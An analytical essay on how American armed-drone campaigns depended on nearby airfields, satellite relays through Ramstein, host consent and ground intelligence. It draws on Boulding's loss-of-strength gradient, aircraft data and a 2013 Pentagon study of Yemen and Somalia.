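# Remote drone warfare and its dependence on nearby bases, host consent and ground intelligence

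## Why distance weakens force, and how armed drones seemed to change that

Remote drone warfare is the use of armed aircraft flown by crews on the ground, who may be on a different continent from the people they attack. The United States began using armed drones in Afghanistan in 2001 and later killed people with them in countries including Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, mostly using crews at bases in the United States. The aircraft took off from runways much closer to their targets. They also depended on relay stations, permission from foreign governments, and intelligence from informants and intercepted phones. These dependencies make it hard to say how far drones freed armed force from geography.

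To strategists, power projection means applying armed force effectively far from one's own territory. The idea that distance makes this harder is much older than drones and has a standard formulation.

### The loss-of-strength gradient

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist and peace activist Kenneth Boulding wrote that a state is strongest at home and that its usable strength falls as it operates further away. He called the rate of that fall the loss-of-strength gradient. Pickering notes in *Proximity, maps and conflict* (2012) that Boulding also summarized the idea as "the further, the weaker".

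Beaumont (2018), in *The furthest the weakest*, explains that Boulding treated military strength as a function of what it costs to move it to and from the fight. The further an army operates from its bases, the longer and more complicated its supply lines become, and the less it can put into the field. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, give an example from Afghanistan. An American soldier's lunch in Arghandab, near Kandahar, might have cost taxpayers about $130 by the time trucks had hauled it from the port of Karachi in Pakistan. Rumour had it that $20 of this could end up with the Taliban along the road. A Taliban fighter's lunch in the same area, which didn't have to come through a foreign port, perhaps cost $10. Demarest et al. admit that these figures are office talk with no written source, so they are unreliable, but they illustrate the kind of cost Boulding had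 in mind.

To illustrate the theory with invented numbers, suppose that two rivals, A and B, lie 4,000 miles apart. A has a strength of 100 at home and B has 40, and each loses 20 for every 1,000 miles it moves from home. At B's capital, A has only 100 − 80 = 20, half of what B has there. The rivals are equal at a point 3,500 miles from A, where A has 100 − 70 = 30 and B, 500 miles from home, has 40 − 10 = 30. Between that point and B's capital, B is stronger than A, even though A has the greater strength at home.

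More generally, if both sides lose strength at the same steady rate *g*, the point of equality lies at a distance from A of

*x* = *D*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/(2*g*)

where *D* is the distance between the rivals and *a* and *b* are their strengths at home. A steep gradient pulls this point towards the middle even when the totals are very unequal. If A is so strong that it outmatches B even on B's own soil, then B is, in Boulding's language, no longer "unconditionally viable".

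In the example A falls short of that, but it has three ways to draw level with B at B's capital:

- It can raise its total strength from 100 to 120, so that 40 survives the journey.
- It can improve its transport, so that it loses 15 per 1,000 miles instead of 20. This flattens the slope, and again 40 arrives.
- It can station 60 of its existing 100 at a forward base 1,000 miles from B. The slope stays as steep as before, but the fall starts from a nearer point, and 40 arrives.

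According to Demarest and colleagues, Boulding, writing during the Cold War, thought the United States would do better to place forces forward in Europe than to increase its total forces, especially its nuclear forces. One reason is that a rival can respond to a build-up with its own. If A goes to 120 and B then goes from 40 to 60, the point of equality returns to where it was, 3,500 miles out. Demarest and colleagues also claim that B could push the point towards A even while A adds more strength than B. This is impossible under the formula if the gradients stay fixed, because the point's position then depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*.

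Forward bases also have drawbacks. In the example, A keeps only 40 at home, and its base is presumably on somebody else's land. Militaries therefore choose between stationing troops forward, where they are easier to sustain, and paying for an expeditionary force that can travel and supply itself. Beaumont describes this choice as one of the most important that any military makes.

The gradient is a way of reasoning about distance, but nobody can look up its value for the United States because strength has no natural unit. Boulding conceded in 1962 that a measure of strength would be difficult to construct, and Pickering reports that by 1989 Boulding considered the task "virtually impossible".

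### The claim that distance had stopped mattering

Boulding himself came to think that forward bases were losing their importance. Transport had become faster and safer, and air power and rockets had brought, in his words, "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile". President George W. Bush also thought that proximity mattered less and less for winning wars, and this became an argument for bringing American forces home from foreign bases. Beaumont finds some support for this view in the bases that the United States and its partners closed after the Cold War, and in the run of successes that expeditionary forces had from the 1991 Gulf War onwards. He thinks the trend then reversed, as rising powers acquired weapons for keeping foreign forces out and so made it harder again to send forces far from home.

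Buhaug and Gleditsch (2006), in *The Death of Distance*, found that distance continued to influence disputes and wars between states as the world globalized, and they rejected the idea that a "virtual world" would end this. Their argument rests on relative cost. Presumably, if transport gets cheaper for everybody, the side closer to the fight still pays less.

That seems right, but even if distance still matters, cheap transport can let the stronger power dominate much more territory. If the gradient is halved for both rivals in the example above, A arrives at B's capital with 60 against B's 40, so B now loses despite having the shorter journey.

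Later work also finds that distance matters. Pickering built ten measures of the distance between states and tested them against records of war from 1946 to 2001, using 553,274 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year. He concluded that distance remains important and that each measure can be significant. Scholars still argue over the gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, holds that researchers who forget it misjudge the relative power of states.

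These statistics have limits here, however. States that are close together may fight more because they can reach each other or because they have more to quarrel about, and only the first reason is Boulding's mechanism. Pickering also excludes distant military bases from his definition of a state's territory, so his data can't show how much a forward base helps. And wars between states differ from a campaign to kill particular people inside a state that can't or won't stop it.

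He gives a more relevant example from the War of the Cities, a phase of the Iran–Iraq war. Commanders massed armaments at the points on the border nearest to the enemy's capital to minimize the distance each attack had to cover. They cared a great deal about where they launched their weapons, even though those weapons could reach a capital from across a border.

### The Predator and the Reaper

Two aircraft carried out most of the American drone campaigns. The MQ-1 Predator is a light propeller aircraft with long, thin wings. Fully loaded, it weighs about as much as a small car. The MQ-9 Reaper is its larger and faster successor. Both carry the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile. The Predator figures below come from a U.S. Air Force (2015) fact sheet and the Pima Air & Space Museum. The figures for the standard Reaper come from Holloman Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper* and Air & Space Forces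 Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

| | Predator | Reaper |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 55 feet | 66 feet |
| Length | 27 feet | 36 feet |
| Maximum take-off weight | 2,250 pounds | 10,500 pounds |
| Payload | 450 pounds | 3,750 pounds |
| Cruising speed | about 84 mph | 230 mph |
| Ceiling | 25,000 feet | up to 50,000 feet |
| Weapons | two Hellfires | up to eight Hellfires, or a mix of Hellfires and guided bombs |
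| Remote crew | pilot and sensor operator | pilot and sensor operator |

The pilot flies the aircraft, and the sensor operator works the cameras and guides the weapons. Both sit in a ground control station, which can be thousands of miles from the aircraft because a satellite link carries their commands.

The aircraft is only part of what a military has to buy and move. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-1B Predator* fact sheet describes the Predator as "a system, not just an aircraft", and a full system has four aircraft, a ground control station and a satellite link. An older version of the fact sheet, *MQ-1 Predator*, also includes about 55 personnel. The Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet includes operations and maintenance crews "for deployed 24-hour missions", so some of these people have to go abroad.

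### The American programmes

The US military used armed drones openly in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, while the CIA ran the covert drone campaign in Pakistan. Both carried out strikes in Yemen. Somalia and Libya were the other main countries where armed drones became a regular tool of American counterterrorism.

According to the Pima Air & Space Museum, Predators flew around two million hours over nine countries, and in their last ten years of service they flew 70,000 sorties and carried out 2,700 strikes. That is about one strike for every 26 sorties, so most of the flying was surveillance. The Air Force retired its last Predators in March 2018. The strike total excludes strikes by the Reaper, which replaced the Predator and is still in service in 2026.

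Counts of the dead are less certain. New America, a research institute in Washington, tracks drone strikes in Pakistan, Libya, Yemen and Somalia. *Counterterrorism from the Sky*, a 2022 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, combines New America's data with US military data from Iraq and a *New York Times* investigation. It estimates that drones may have killed at least 3,000 civilians in six countries since 2001. This figure is loose because the military data that CSIS cites for the campaign against the Islamic State cover all air strikes, including many by crewed aircraft. CSIS also complains that secrecy about drone use limits what anyone can work out.

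The American military presence in Afghanistan ended on August 31, 2021. The Biden administration then announced a shift to over-the-horizon operations, which means watching and striking targets in a country from bases outside it, with no forces on the ground. This shift was the clearest test so far of the belief that drones could work without a nearby presence.

### Three distances in the word "remote"

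CSIS says the whole policy rests on the belief that advanced technology, above all drones, could supply intelligence from intercepted signals and even replace operations on the ground. It is sceptical of this, but accepts that the United States doesn't necessarily need partnerships with the countries closest to a threat, because drones can stay in the air for so long.

Part of the difficulty in judging this is that "remote" covers three separate distances, and a drone affects each of them differently.

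Drones put far more distance between the crew and the aircraft, but they reduced the danger to the crew. A fighter pilot sits in the aircraft, while a Reaper pilot may be an ocean away from it. Demarest and colleagues use the term "risk distance" for the distance beyond which it would be imprudent to continue. A border can set that limit as firmly as a mountain range. A squad chasing guerrillas stops at the frontier because its senior commanders fear the consequences of crossing, and this is how the Taliban came to have sanctuaries in Pakistan. A drone changes the calculation because its loss across the border leaves no dead or captured pilot.

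A drone has to fly from its airfield to the target on its own fuel. A Predator has a range of 770 miles and a standard Reaper 1,150, so neither could fly from the United States to Afghanistan. On Boulding's diagram, the drone's strength therefore falls with distance from the runway, wherever the pilot is.

**From the decision-maker to knowledge of the target.** Drones did bring something new here, because they can watch a place for far longer than crewed aircraft can. But a commander can watch a man for days without learning who he is. In "signature strikes", crews attacked people whose behaviour fitted a pattern that analysts associated with militants. According to CSIS, the officials who made the decision often knew neither who the people were nor how many there were. CSIS also cites a 2013 study by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who found that over one year in Afghanistan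 drones were ten times more deadly to civilians than crewed aircraft were. One year in one country is thin evidence, and the CSIS brief doesn't establish why the gap arose, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that watching people from above for a long time is enough to know who they are.

CSIS sees a paradox in this because drones need intelligence to hit the right people, and a smaller presence on the ground reduces the variety, quantity and quality of that intelligence. If so, a government that withdraws its forces and relies on drones instead will tend to lose some of the intelligence that made the drones effective.

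The drone clearly reduced the danger to its crew. Whether it also made the distance from airfield to target matter less, or gave decision-makers better knowledge of the target area, depends on how the whole system worked, starting with how a pilot in Nevada controlled an aircraft over Afghanistan.

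## How a drone is flown from another continent

The US Air Force calls its method remote split operations. A launch and recovery crew near the airfield handles takeoff and landing, and a mission crew, usually in the United States, flies the drone by satellite in between. Each crew has its own pilot, sensor operator and ground control station.

### One sortie

A drone flight begins with hands-on work at the airfield. McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* describes a squadron that launched Predators from Southwest Asia for the war against the Islamic State. Maintainers prepare the aircraft, then the local crew inspects it on the flight line and reviews its maintenance forms. The crew then moves to the control station, runs its checklists and monitors the data links. The squadron doesn't launch in ground fog, and the Predator is so light that crosswinds make it hard to land smoothly.

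The local pilot takes off using a C-band radio, which sends commands directly from a ground antenna to the aircraft and needs a clear line of sight. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* describes the next steps. The local crew powers up a second radio on the aircraft, a Ku-band satellite terminal, and climbs to the handover altitude. Maintainers confirm that the satellite link is good, and the mission crew in the United States takes control. In 2003 the handover took place at about 1,000 feet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War From Afar* (2003).

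A regional air operations centre tells the mission crew where to fly the aircraft and can change the task in mid-flight. A mission intelligence coordinator works alongside the pilot and sensor operator and passes them information about threats and terrain, while a separate group of imagery analysts watches the same video from elsewhere. The flight can last longer than a working day, so crews work in shifts. The last crew flies the drone back to the airspace near its base, where the local crew takes over again and lands it.

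### Why the delay matters most near the ground

The Air Force kept a crew beside the runway because commands sent by satellite arrive late. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the one-way delay at between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds. The delay affects both the picture sent to the pilot and the correction sent back, so the aircraft responds to an event at least 0.5 to 2 seconds late, plus the pilot's reaction time. SatNews (2009) also gave a two-second delay as the reason for having landing crews in the region. A squadron commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor* gave a figure of six seconds, which is far outside this range and probably unreliable.

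Engineers can't remove all of this delay. The usual communications satellites stay about 22,300 miles above the equator, so a signal must travel at least 44,600 miles up and back down. At the speed of light that takes 0.24 seconds, which is nearly all of Thirtyacre's lowest figure. The rest presumably comes from the ground network and the equipment that encodes and decodes the signal.

Suppose a gust lifts one wing just before landing. The pilot sees this late and corrects it, but the picture doesn't change right away, so he corrects again. By the time the first correction shows up on the screen, the second is already on its way, and the aircraft rolls too far the other way. There is room to recover from this at 20,000 feet, but little on final approach, when the aircraft is close to the ground and covers nearly 300 feet in two seconds at, say, 100 mph.

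Thirtyacre tested the effect of delay on 29 experienced fighter pilots in 348 simulated dogfights. With short delays, pilots tended to roll past the angle they wanted or stop short of it. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also had trouble controlling their speed, because the throttle also responded late. A round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered their scores in the faster fights by 0.406, on a scale from −1 to 1. Dogfights are harder than landings and the simulated aircraft was a fast jet, so these numbers don't carry over to a Predator. But landing also requires precise control of roll and speed in little time.

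The Air Force knew about the control delay before it armed the Predator. In a flight test for his thesis, *Improving UAV Handling Qualities Using Time Delay Compensation*, Thurling (2000) gave pilots a display that predicted how the drone would respond to their commands. They could tolerate twice as much delay with it, but they didn't follow the target any more accurately. Navy engineers crashed hundreds of simulated Predators and other drones to find the delay at which operators lost control (Milliman, *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing*). For the war in Afghanistan, the simpler solution was to send a second crew to the airfield, where the radio delay is negligible.

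### From Nevada to the aircraft by way of Germany

The local crew can't fly the whole mission by its own radio because the Earth gets in the way. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *h* the height of the aircraft, an antenna on flat ground loses sight of it at a distance of roughly

*d* = √(2*Rh*)

An aircraft at 20,000 feet has a line of sight of about 173 miles, though mountains can shorten it. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* puts the practical range of the C-band radio at about 170 miles from the base.

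A single satellite can link a drone over Kandahar to a pilot in the same part of the world, but not to one in Nevada. A satellite that stays over one point on the equator is below the horizon for anyone more than about 81 degrees of longitude away. Nevada and Kandahar are nearly 180 degrees apart, so no such satellite is visible from both, and the signal needs a relay in between. A second satellite could relay it, but would add at least 0.24 seconds in each direction. A fibre-optic cable is much quicker. Light in glass covers the roughly 5,500 miles from Nevada to Germany in about a twentieth of a second, though a real cable takes a longer route.

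The United States built its relay around such a cable. The most detailed public description comes from leaked top-secret slides dated July 2012, which are the basis of The Intercept's *Germany is the Tell-Tale Heart of America's Drone War* (2015). Commands travel from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, or another American control station, under the Atlantic to Ramstein, a large US air base in Germany. An antenna there sends them to a satellite, which relays them to the drone. Video returns through Ramstein to the crew and to intelligence sites in the United States. In 2019 a German court accepted that the control data took this route, as Rešlová records in *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*.

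People at Ramstein also have to keep the connection working. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator quoted by Airwars, said crews called the base before and after every mission and whenever the signal was weak. Staff there gave them the codes they needed to connect to the relay.

In a 2010 budget request, the Air Force wrote that without the Ramstein station "weapon strikes cannot be supported". It had a reason to put this strongly because it was asking for money, but in 2011 it also requested $15 million for a similar station at Sigonella in Italy, to avoid a single point of failure. Construction there was still unfinished in late 2014. The plan for Sigonella suggests that Ramstein was replaceable in principle. Any secure site would do if it had a line of sight to the right satellites and a fast cable to the United States. Losing Ramstein before another site was ready would still have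 been a serious problem, and Bryant thought the United States would then have had to send more crews to fly drones from nearby.

When President Obama expanded the drone campaigns in 2009, the military found a gap in its satellite coverage. According to The Intercept, the commercial operator Intelsat moved its Galaxy-26 satellite from over the United States to over the Indian Ocean after an urgent Pentagon request.

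### How the pilots moved to the United States

The Predator was not designed to be flown from the other side of the world. The Pentagon memo that started the programme in 1993 asked for a drone that could fly 500 miles from its launch point and then stay over its target for at least 24 hours. Early Predators could send video by satellite, but FAS notes that all the system's support equipment, including a 20-foot satellite dish, had to be in one place. In 1996, the US Army flew Predators over Bosnia from Taszar in Hungary.

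In 2000 the CIA wanted to find Osama bin Laden, who it suspected was living at a camp near Kandahar. Parts of Iran, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan were within 500 miles of the camp. According to Worldcrunch, a control station, satellite terminals and a command post would have attracted attention in any of these countries, even if the government had agreed to host them. The journalist Richard Whittle wrote the main history of these events, and the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014) contains documents he collected for it.

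An Air Force scientist worked out how to separate the pilots from the airfield. The Predators took off from a remote airfield in Uzbekistan with the government's permission, while the pilots sat in a control station parked at Ramstein, which was secure and within range of a satellite that covered Afghanistan. The flights began in September 2000. Bierbauer, Cooter and Marks (2021), who took part in the operation, count 15 missions that year, and the unit filmed bin Laden at least twice.

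These aircraft were unarmed. The Air Force was already working on a version with Hellfire missiles because General John Jumper had wanted a way to hit moving targets since the 1999 war in Kosovo. Once officials began to consider using the armed version to kill bin Laden, a Defense Department lawyer objected that a pilot couldn't fire from German soil without the German government's permission. The agreement under which American troops were stationed in Germany required this. The planners feared that Germany would refuse or that the plan would leak, so they looked at putting the control station on a ship or in another European country.

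They eventually moved the control station to CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia, and connected it by transatlantic cable to the relay, which stayed at Ramstein. The order to fire would now come from the United States, although the signal still passed through Germany. The published documents confirm that the unit worked from Ramstein in 2000 and from Langley in September 2001. The story of the lawyer's objection seems to depend mainly on Whittle's reporting.

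The Langley team was assembling on the morning of September 11, 2001. An airlift for the operation began the next day, and the first flight took place on September 17. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October, the team fired the first Hellfire that a Predator had used in combat. In May 2002 a unit headquartered at the Indian Springs base in Nevada (later renamed Creech) replaced the Langley team. That month, the head of Air Combat Command approved remote split operations for Predator units generally. In 2003 a pilot in the United States fired on a target in Iraq.

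Bierbauer and colleagues' slides contradict each other about how far away the pilots were. One puts them 14,000 miles from the airfield in the final arrangement, and another puts them over 6,000 miles from the target. The slides consistently place the target up to 500 miles from the launch airfield, both in the original design and in the versions with pilots in Germany and with pilots in America.

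### The people behind one orbit

The military counts drone coverage in orbits. One orbit is surveillance of one area 24 hours a day, with several aircraft taking turns. Most of the people needed for an orbit are not pilots.

The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) shows 63 people at the launch and recovery site. Fifty-five maintain the four aircraft, and the rest are four pilots and four sensor operators. The staff elsewhere include ten pilots, ten sensor operators and ten mission coordinators. Another 30 people work on the video and 12 on signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and the locations of phones and other transmitters. With managers, tactics specialists and other maintainers, the total is just over 200 people, about three in ten of whom are at the launch and recovery site.

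The Air Force's own figure is lower, at about 170 people per orbit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) projected that the drone workforce would grow from 2,100 people in 2005 to 9,900 in 2017, and planned for 65 Predator and Reaper orbits from May 2014. If the number of orbits stayed at 65, there would be about 150 people per orbit in 2017. The figures may differ because of who is counted in the workforce, but all of them are far higher than the one pilot per aircraft that people often imagine.

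In 2003 a Predator deployment usually took 60 people, and moving the pilots home let about two dozen of them stay in the United States. *War From Afar* describes this reduction in deployed staff as modest. With four Predators sent to the Iraq war, it shrank the American presence in the region by only about 100 people.

Remote operation brought a bigger gain in flexibility. A mission crew in Nevada could work over Iraq one day and Afghanistan the next without relocating, though the ground crews still had to move with the aircraft. A smaller forward team also needs fewer guards and less food, housing and transport. In Boulding's terms, remote operation lowered the cost of moving part of the force and left the cost of moving the rest about the same.

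### Lost links and open video

All of this depends on a communications network that the Air Force put together in a hurry. *RPA Vector* acknowledges that nobody had optimized the network or fully planned its future. It had no permanent programme and relied on war funding and day-to-day budgets. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board had already warned in April 2011, in a report quoted by UAS Vision, that limited communications led to delays, vulnerable links and lost-link events.

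When a drone loses its data connection to its crew, which is called a lost link, it follows instructions stored on board. These don't always save the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives a second-by-second account of an accident at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on August 22, 2023, in which the combination of automatic and human control went wrong.

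The local crew had taken control of a returning Reaper by line-of-sight radio about 16 minutes earlier. The pilot had meant to use the automatic landing system, but the drone was too high on its approach, so he landed it by hand. It touched down normally and he moved the throttle to idle. Three seconds later the link failed. The drone correctly went to full power and took off again by itself to get away from the ground while it tried to reconnect.

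The link came back six seconds after the Reaper left the runway. Control returned automatically to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle, so the engine went to idle and the drone lost speed and stalled. The pilot then pushed the throttle fully forward but pulled the nose up too steeply, which made the stall worse. The drone, valued at $21.5 million, hit the runway 33 seconds after its first touchdown.

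Investigators blamed both the lost link and the crew, who should have matched the throttle to the automatic climb or kept the control station disconnected. The drone climbed safely while the link was down, then crashed because the link returned with the throttle at the wrong setting. The crew knew about earlier problems with the data link, and maintainers had already replaced an antenna twice. A crew beside the runway avoids the satellite delay but can still lose its radio link, as this one did.

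Links have failed in wartime too. The US had lost at least 45 Reapers in the war with Iran by August 2026, when a US official told reporters that some had crashed after their communications failed rather than being shot down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* doesn't name the official or give the number of these crashes. It also doesn't give a cause for the communications failures, so they aren't evidence that Iran jammed the links, though it may have.

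An opponent can also watch a drone's video without disrupting the link. The Center for Public Integrity reported that in November 2001 the British satellite enthusiast John Locker noticed new channels on a commercial satellite, which turned out to carry unprotected American surveillance video. In Iraq, militants recorded video from US drones with cheap commercial software, and American forces found the recordings on captured laptops in 2008 and 2009. The Scientific Advisory Board, quoted in *U.S. Air Force Study Reports Vulnerabilities in Drone C2 Systems* (Carr, 2011), explained that ground troops without security clearances sometimes needed the video, which could require an unencrypted broadcast.

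Watching a drone's video is much easier than controlling the drone, but it can still warn people that they are under surveillance. The board treated false or hijacked control signals as a separate danger that could cause the Air Force to lose the aircraft, and it noted that equipment for jamming commercial satellite links was widely available.

### Taking off and landing by satellite

The Air Force has since found a way to land drones without a local pilot. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, demonstrated take-off and landing by satellite in 2017, and an Air Force test squadron did it without local ground control in 2021. The method, called satellite launch and recovery, uses an autopilot on the aircraft to make the small, rapid corrections, so they no longer have to cross the satellite link. The signal still takes as long to arrive, but the distant crew now only supervises and intervenes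 if something looks wrong.

According to Munguia in *SLR*, the forward team no longer needs local pilots and sensor operators, their control stations or the antennas for line-of-sight radio. Maintainers still have to inspect, repair and refuel the drone and load its weapons. They also start the aircraft with a portable control unit and then transfer it to the crew in the United States.

Launching and landing drones by satellite reportedly takes far fewer people and much less equipment. Earlier deployments took about 55 maintainers and a lot of equipment, while recent exercises used 10 people and a pallet and a half of gear, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. In a demonstration in Poland, eight people did work that had traditionally taken 30 to 150, according to Gocso's *USAFE-AFAFRICA demonstrates breakthrough mobile MQ-9A satellite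 launch, recovery package*.

These comparisons probably overstate the reduction in local staff. Removing the local aircrew would take only eight people off The Guardian's chart. Most of the reduction has to come from using fewer maintainers and training each of them to do several jobs. That may work well for a short visit. The ten maintainers in one exercise looked after two Reapers at an American base in North Dakota for less than two weeks, and they borrowed the base's towing tractors and other ground equipment. Neither the exercise nor the Polish demonstration tested whether so few people could keep an orbit going for months, with four aircraft wearing out and weapons to load.

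The new method also makes the satellite link more important. If the link fails near the airfield, a local crew with its own radio can take over. Without that crew, the drone presumably has to rely on its autopilot until the link returns. The Air Force intends to stop all manual take-offs and landings eventually, but it still had a launch and recovery crew at Kanoya in 2023. That crew's pilot had to abandon an automatic landing.

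On December 10, 2022, the Air Force carried out its first operation in a combat zone to refuel and relaunch a Reaper without returning it to an established base. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Reaper, controlled by a Florida-based squadron, landed at an undisclosed air base in Southwest Asia, refueled and took off again to continue its mission. The operation used satellite launch and recovery and needed no local pilot, but a large crewed transport aircraft supplied the fuel and flew in the specialists who pumped it.

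## Why the aircraft still needed airfields near the target

A satellite link can let pilots land a drone without being near the runway, but the drone still needs somewhere to take off and enough fuel to return. It can't watch the target while flying to and from the airfield, so a closer airfield allows more surveillance per flight.

### Time on station

A drone's time on station is the part of a flight that it spends over the target area. It equals the drone's endurance minus the time it takes to fly out and back:

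*T* = *E* − 2*d*/*v*

where *E* is the endurance in hours, *d* the distance to the target and *v* the cruising speed.

A drone that can fly for 20 hours at 300 km/h (about 186 mph) can spend 19 hours over a target 150 km from its airfield, because the round trip takes one hour. If the target is 450 km away, the drone has 17 hours there, and at 1,000 km it has about 13.3. At 3,000 km it would have to turn back as soon as it arrived.

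One orbit therefore takes 24/*T* flights a day. Each aircraft also has to spend time on the ground between flights. If that takes *G* hours, an aircraft covers the target for *T* hours in every cycle of *E* + *G* hours, and the orbit needs

*N* = (*E* + *G*)/*T*

aircraft, rounded up. The table assumes ten hours on the ground.

| Distance to target | Time on station | Flights per day for one orbit | Aircraft for one orbit |
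|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 19 hours | 1.3 | 2 |
| 450 km | 17 hours | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1,000 km | 13.3 hours | 1.8 | 3 |
| 2,000 km | 6.7 hours | 3.6 | 5 |
| 2,500 km | 3.3 hours | 7.2 | 9 |
| 3,000 km | none | impossible | impossible |

These numbers are minimums and include no spare for a drone that breaks down. The Air Force usually had four Predators for each orbit, but during a surge in 2008 it kept up 24 orbits with 76 aircraft, or just over three each, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

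Boulding had no natural unit for strength, but hours on station can serve as one for surveillance. They fall in a straight line as the distance from base to target grows, like the strength of a state in the Boulding diagram that Pickering reproduces. In this example, the drone loses 6.7 hours on station for every 1,000 km.

The number of aircraft needed to sustain an orbit rises slowly with distance at first and then very steeply, because each aircraft spends less time over the target and the same 24 hours must still be covered. Moving the airfield from 150 km to 1,000 km away adds one aircraft, while moving it from 2,000 km to 2,500 km adds four. This drone could therefore work quite well from a neighbouring country, but a round trip between Nevada and Kandahar would take it over 80 hours.

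The formula overstates the drone's performance. It assumes a straight route, although a drone may have to fly around a country that hasn't let it cross. It also treats speed and endurance as independent, but an aircraft usually stays up longest when it flies slower than its normal cruising speed.

The ranges in official fact sheets can't replace this calculation. The Reaper would cover its published range in five hours at cruising speed, but it can stay in the air far longer, so the published figure can't be the distance it can fly on full tanks.

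Distance also delays the response when a new lead comes in and no drone is overhead. The drone in the example needs half an hour to reach a target 150 km away and three hours and 20 minutes to reach one 1,000 km away, by which time someone travelling by car could be far away.

### The Pentagon's study of Somalia and Yemen

The best public evidence on distance comes from a secret study by a Pentagon task force on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The Intercept published the study's full set of slides, dated February 2013, as *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015), and its executive summary, dated May 2013, as *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015). According to the slides, IBM did much of the analysis.

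The study team looked at Task Force 48-4, a special operations unit that hunted members of al-Qaeda and al-Shabaab in Yemen and Somalia. They interviewed its staff between July and October 2012 and collected data on its operations from January 2011 to June 2012. The unit's aircraft flew from Camp Lemonnier in Djibouti, Arba Minch in Ethiopia and Manda Bay in Kenya, and it had a few small drones on ships.

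In Iraq, 80% of operations to kill or capture someone took place within 150 km of an airfield. The study's analysts put the equivalent distance at 450 km for Yemen and over 1,000 km for Somalia. The meaning of "equivalent" is not entirely clear. The task force completed only three operations in Somalia in 18 months, too few for a meaningful percentage, so the comparison probably uses the places it was watching. It was watching 225 places in Yemen, on average 471 km from the Djibouti airfield, and 362 in Somalia, on average 1,065 km away.

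The analysts found that aircraft spent about half of their flight time in transit and that each flight produced 38% fewer orbits than in other theatres. These findings are reasonably consistent. If flights in the other theatres were equally long, the 38% gap would mean that aircraft there spent about a fifth of their time in transit.

The slides also give the total time lost in transit as 36,392 hours, or almost three orbits (2.8, at about 13,100 hours for one orbit maintained over 18 months). The task force received about 3.8 orbits across both countries. Transit therefore took about 42% of the combined total, so "half" looks slightly rounded up.

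The Pentagon had a reason to stress these problems. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* points out that the study circulated while the Obama administration was discussing moving most of the drone programme from the CIA to the Pentagon, and the military was eager to argue for more bases and drones. This is a reason to be careful with the study's account of what the task force needed, but it matters less for the distances, which anyone can check on a map.

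### Why so much of the flying went on transit

The drone in the worked example spends only 15% of its flight in transit at 450 km and 33% at 1,000 km, well short of half. It is better than anything the task force had, because it combines the endurance of a Predator with roughly the speed of a Reaper. The study lists these figures for the real aircraft, with speeds converted here from knots:

| Aircraft | Cruising speed | Maximum endurance | Time over Sana'a | Time over Mogadishu |
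|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 130–167 km/h | 20 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Reaper | 324 km/h | 14 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| U-28 (crewed) | 500 km/h | 6 hours | 3 hours | none listed |

The U-28, a small crewed surveillance plane, is fast but can stay up for only six hours, and a flight to Sana'a, the Yemeni capital, used half of that. The Predator could fly for 20 hours, but so slowly that it spent 14 of them getting to Mogadishu and back.

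According to The Intercept, crewed planes made most of the flights over Yemen in June 2012 because there weren't enough drones. The analysts called the U-28 "very inefficient" as a substitute and calculated that it took more than 4.5 times as many flights to produce an orbit. On average, 15 flights a day over Yemen produced 2.9 orbits, or only about 4.6 hours of surveillance per flight, compared with 17 for the hypothetical drone at 450 km. Over Somalia, four flights a day produced 0.9 orbits. That was slightly more per flight, about 5.4 hours, even though the targets were much further from Djibouti. The analysts suggested that the task force had based its short-endurance planes closer to their targets in Somalia.

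So in Yemen, the choice of aircraft mattered at least as much as the distance. The Yemen case also shows that drones were a real improvement. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* likewise found that surveillance drones flew about twice as many hours a year as comparable crewed aircraft, because their flights were longer. The drones were also lost at a considerably higher rate.

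Distance, which the study emphasises, can't by itself explain why American forces completed far fewer operations in Yemen than in Afghanistan. In Afghanistan, 80% of targets were within 400 km, hardly closer than the 450 km given for Yemen. Yet at the time of the study, American forces were completing around six operations a day in Afghanistan, against roughly one every five days in Yemen (the same slide also gives one every two weeks, so the Yemeni figure is uncertain). The study's own analysts put most of the delay down to a lack of intelligence from captured people and documents.

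### Too few orbits

The task force had less coverage than US Special Operations Command had approved for it, and this remained true after it received more aircraft.

| | Yemen | Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits delivered during the study | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Orbits approved as necessary | 6 | 3 |
| Orbits delivered by February 2013 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Orbits approved by February 2013 | 8 | 5 |

Deliveries to Somalia doubled, but the shortfall grew from 2.1 orbits to 3.1 because the requirement rose by more. In Yemen the shortfall grew from 3.2 to 4.1. Such a requirement is partly a request for resources, and a unit that hunts people from the air can be expected to want more aircraft.

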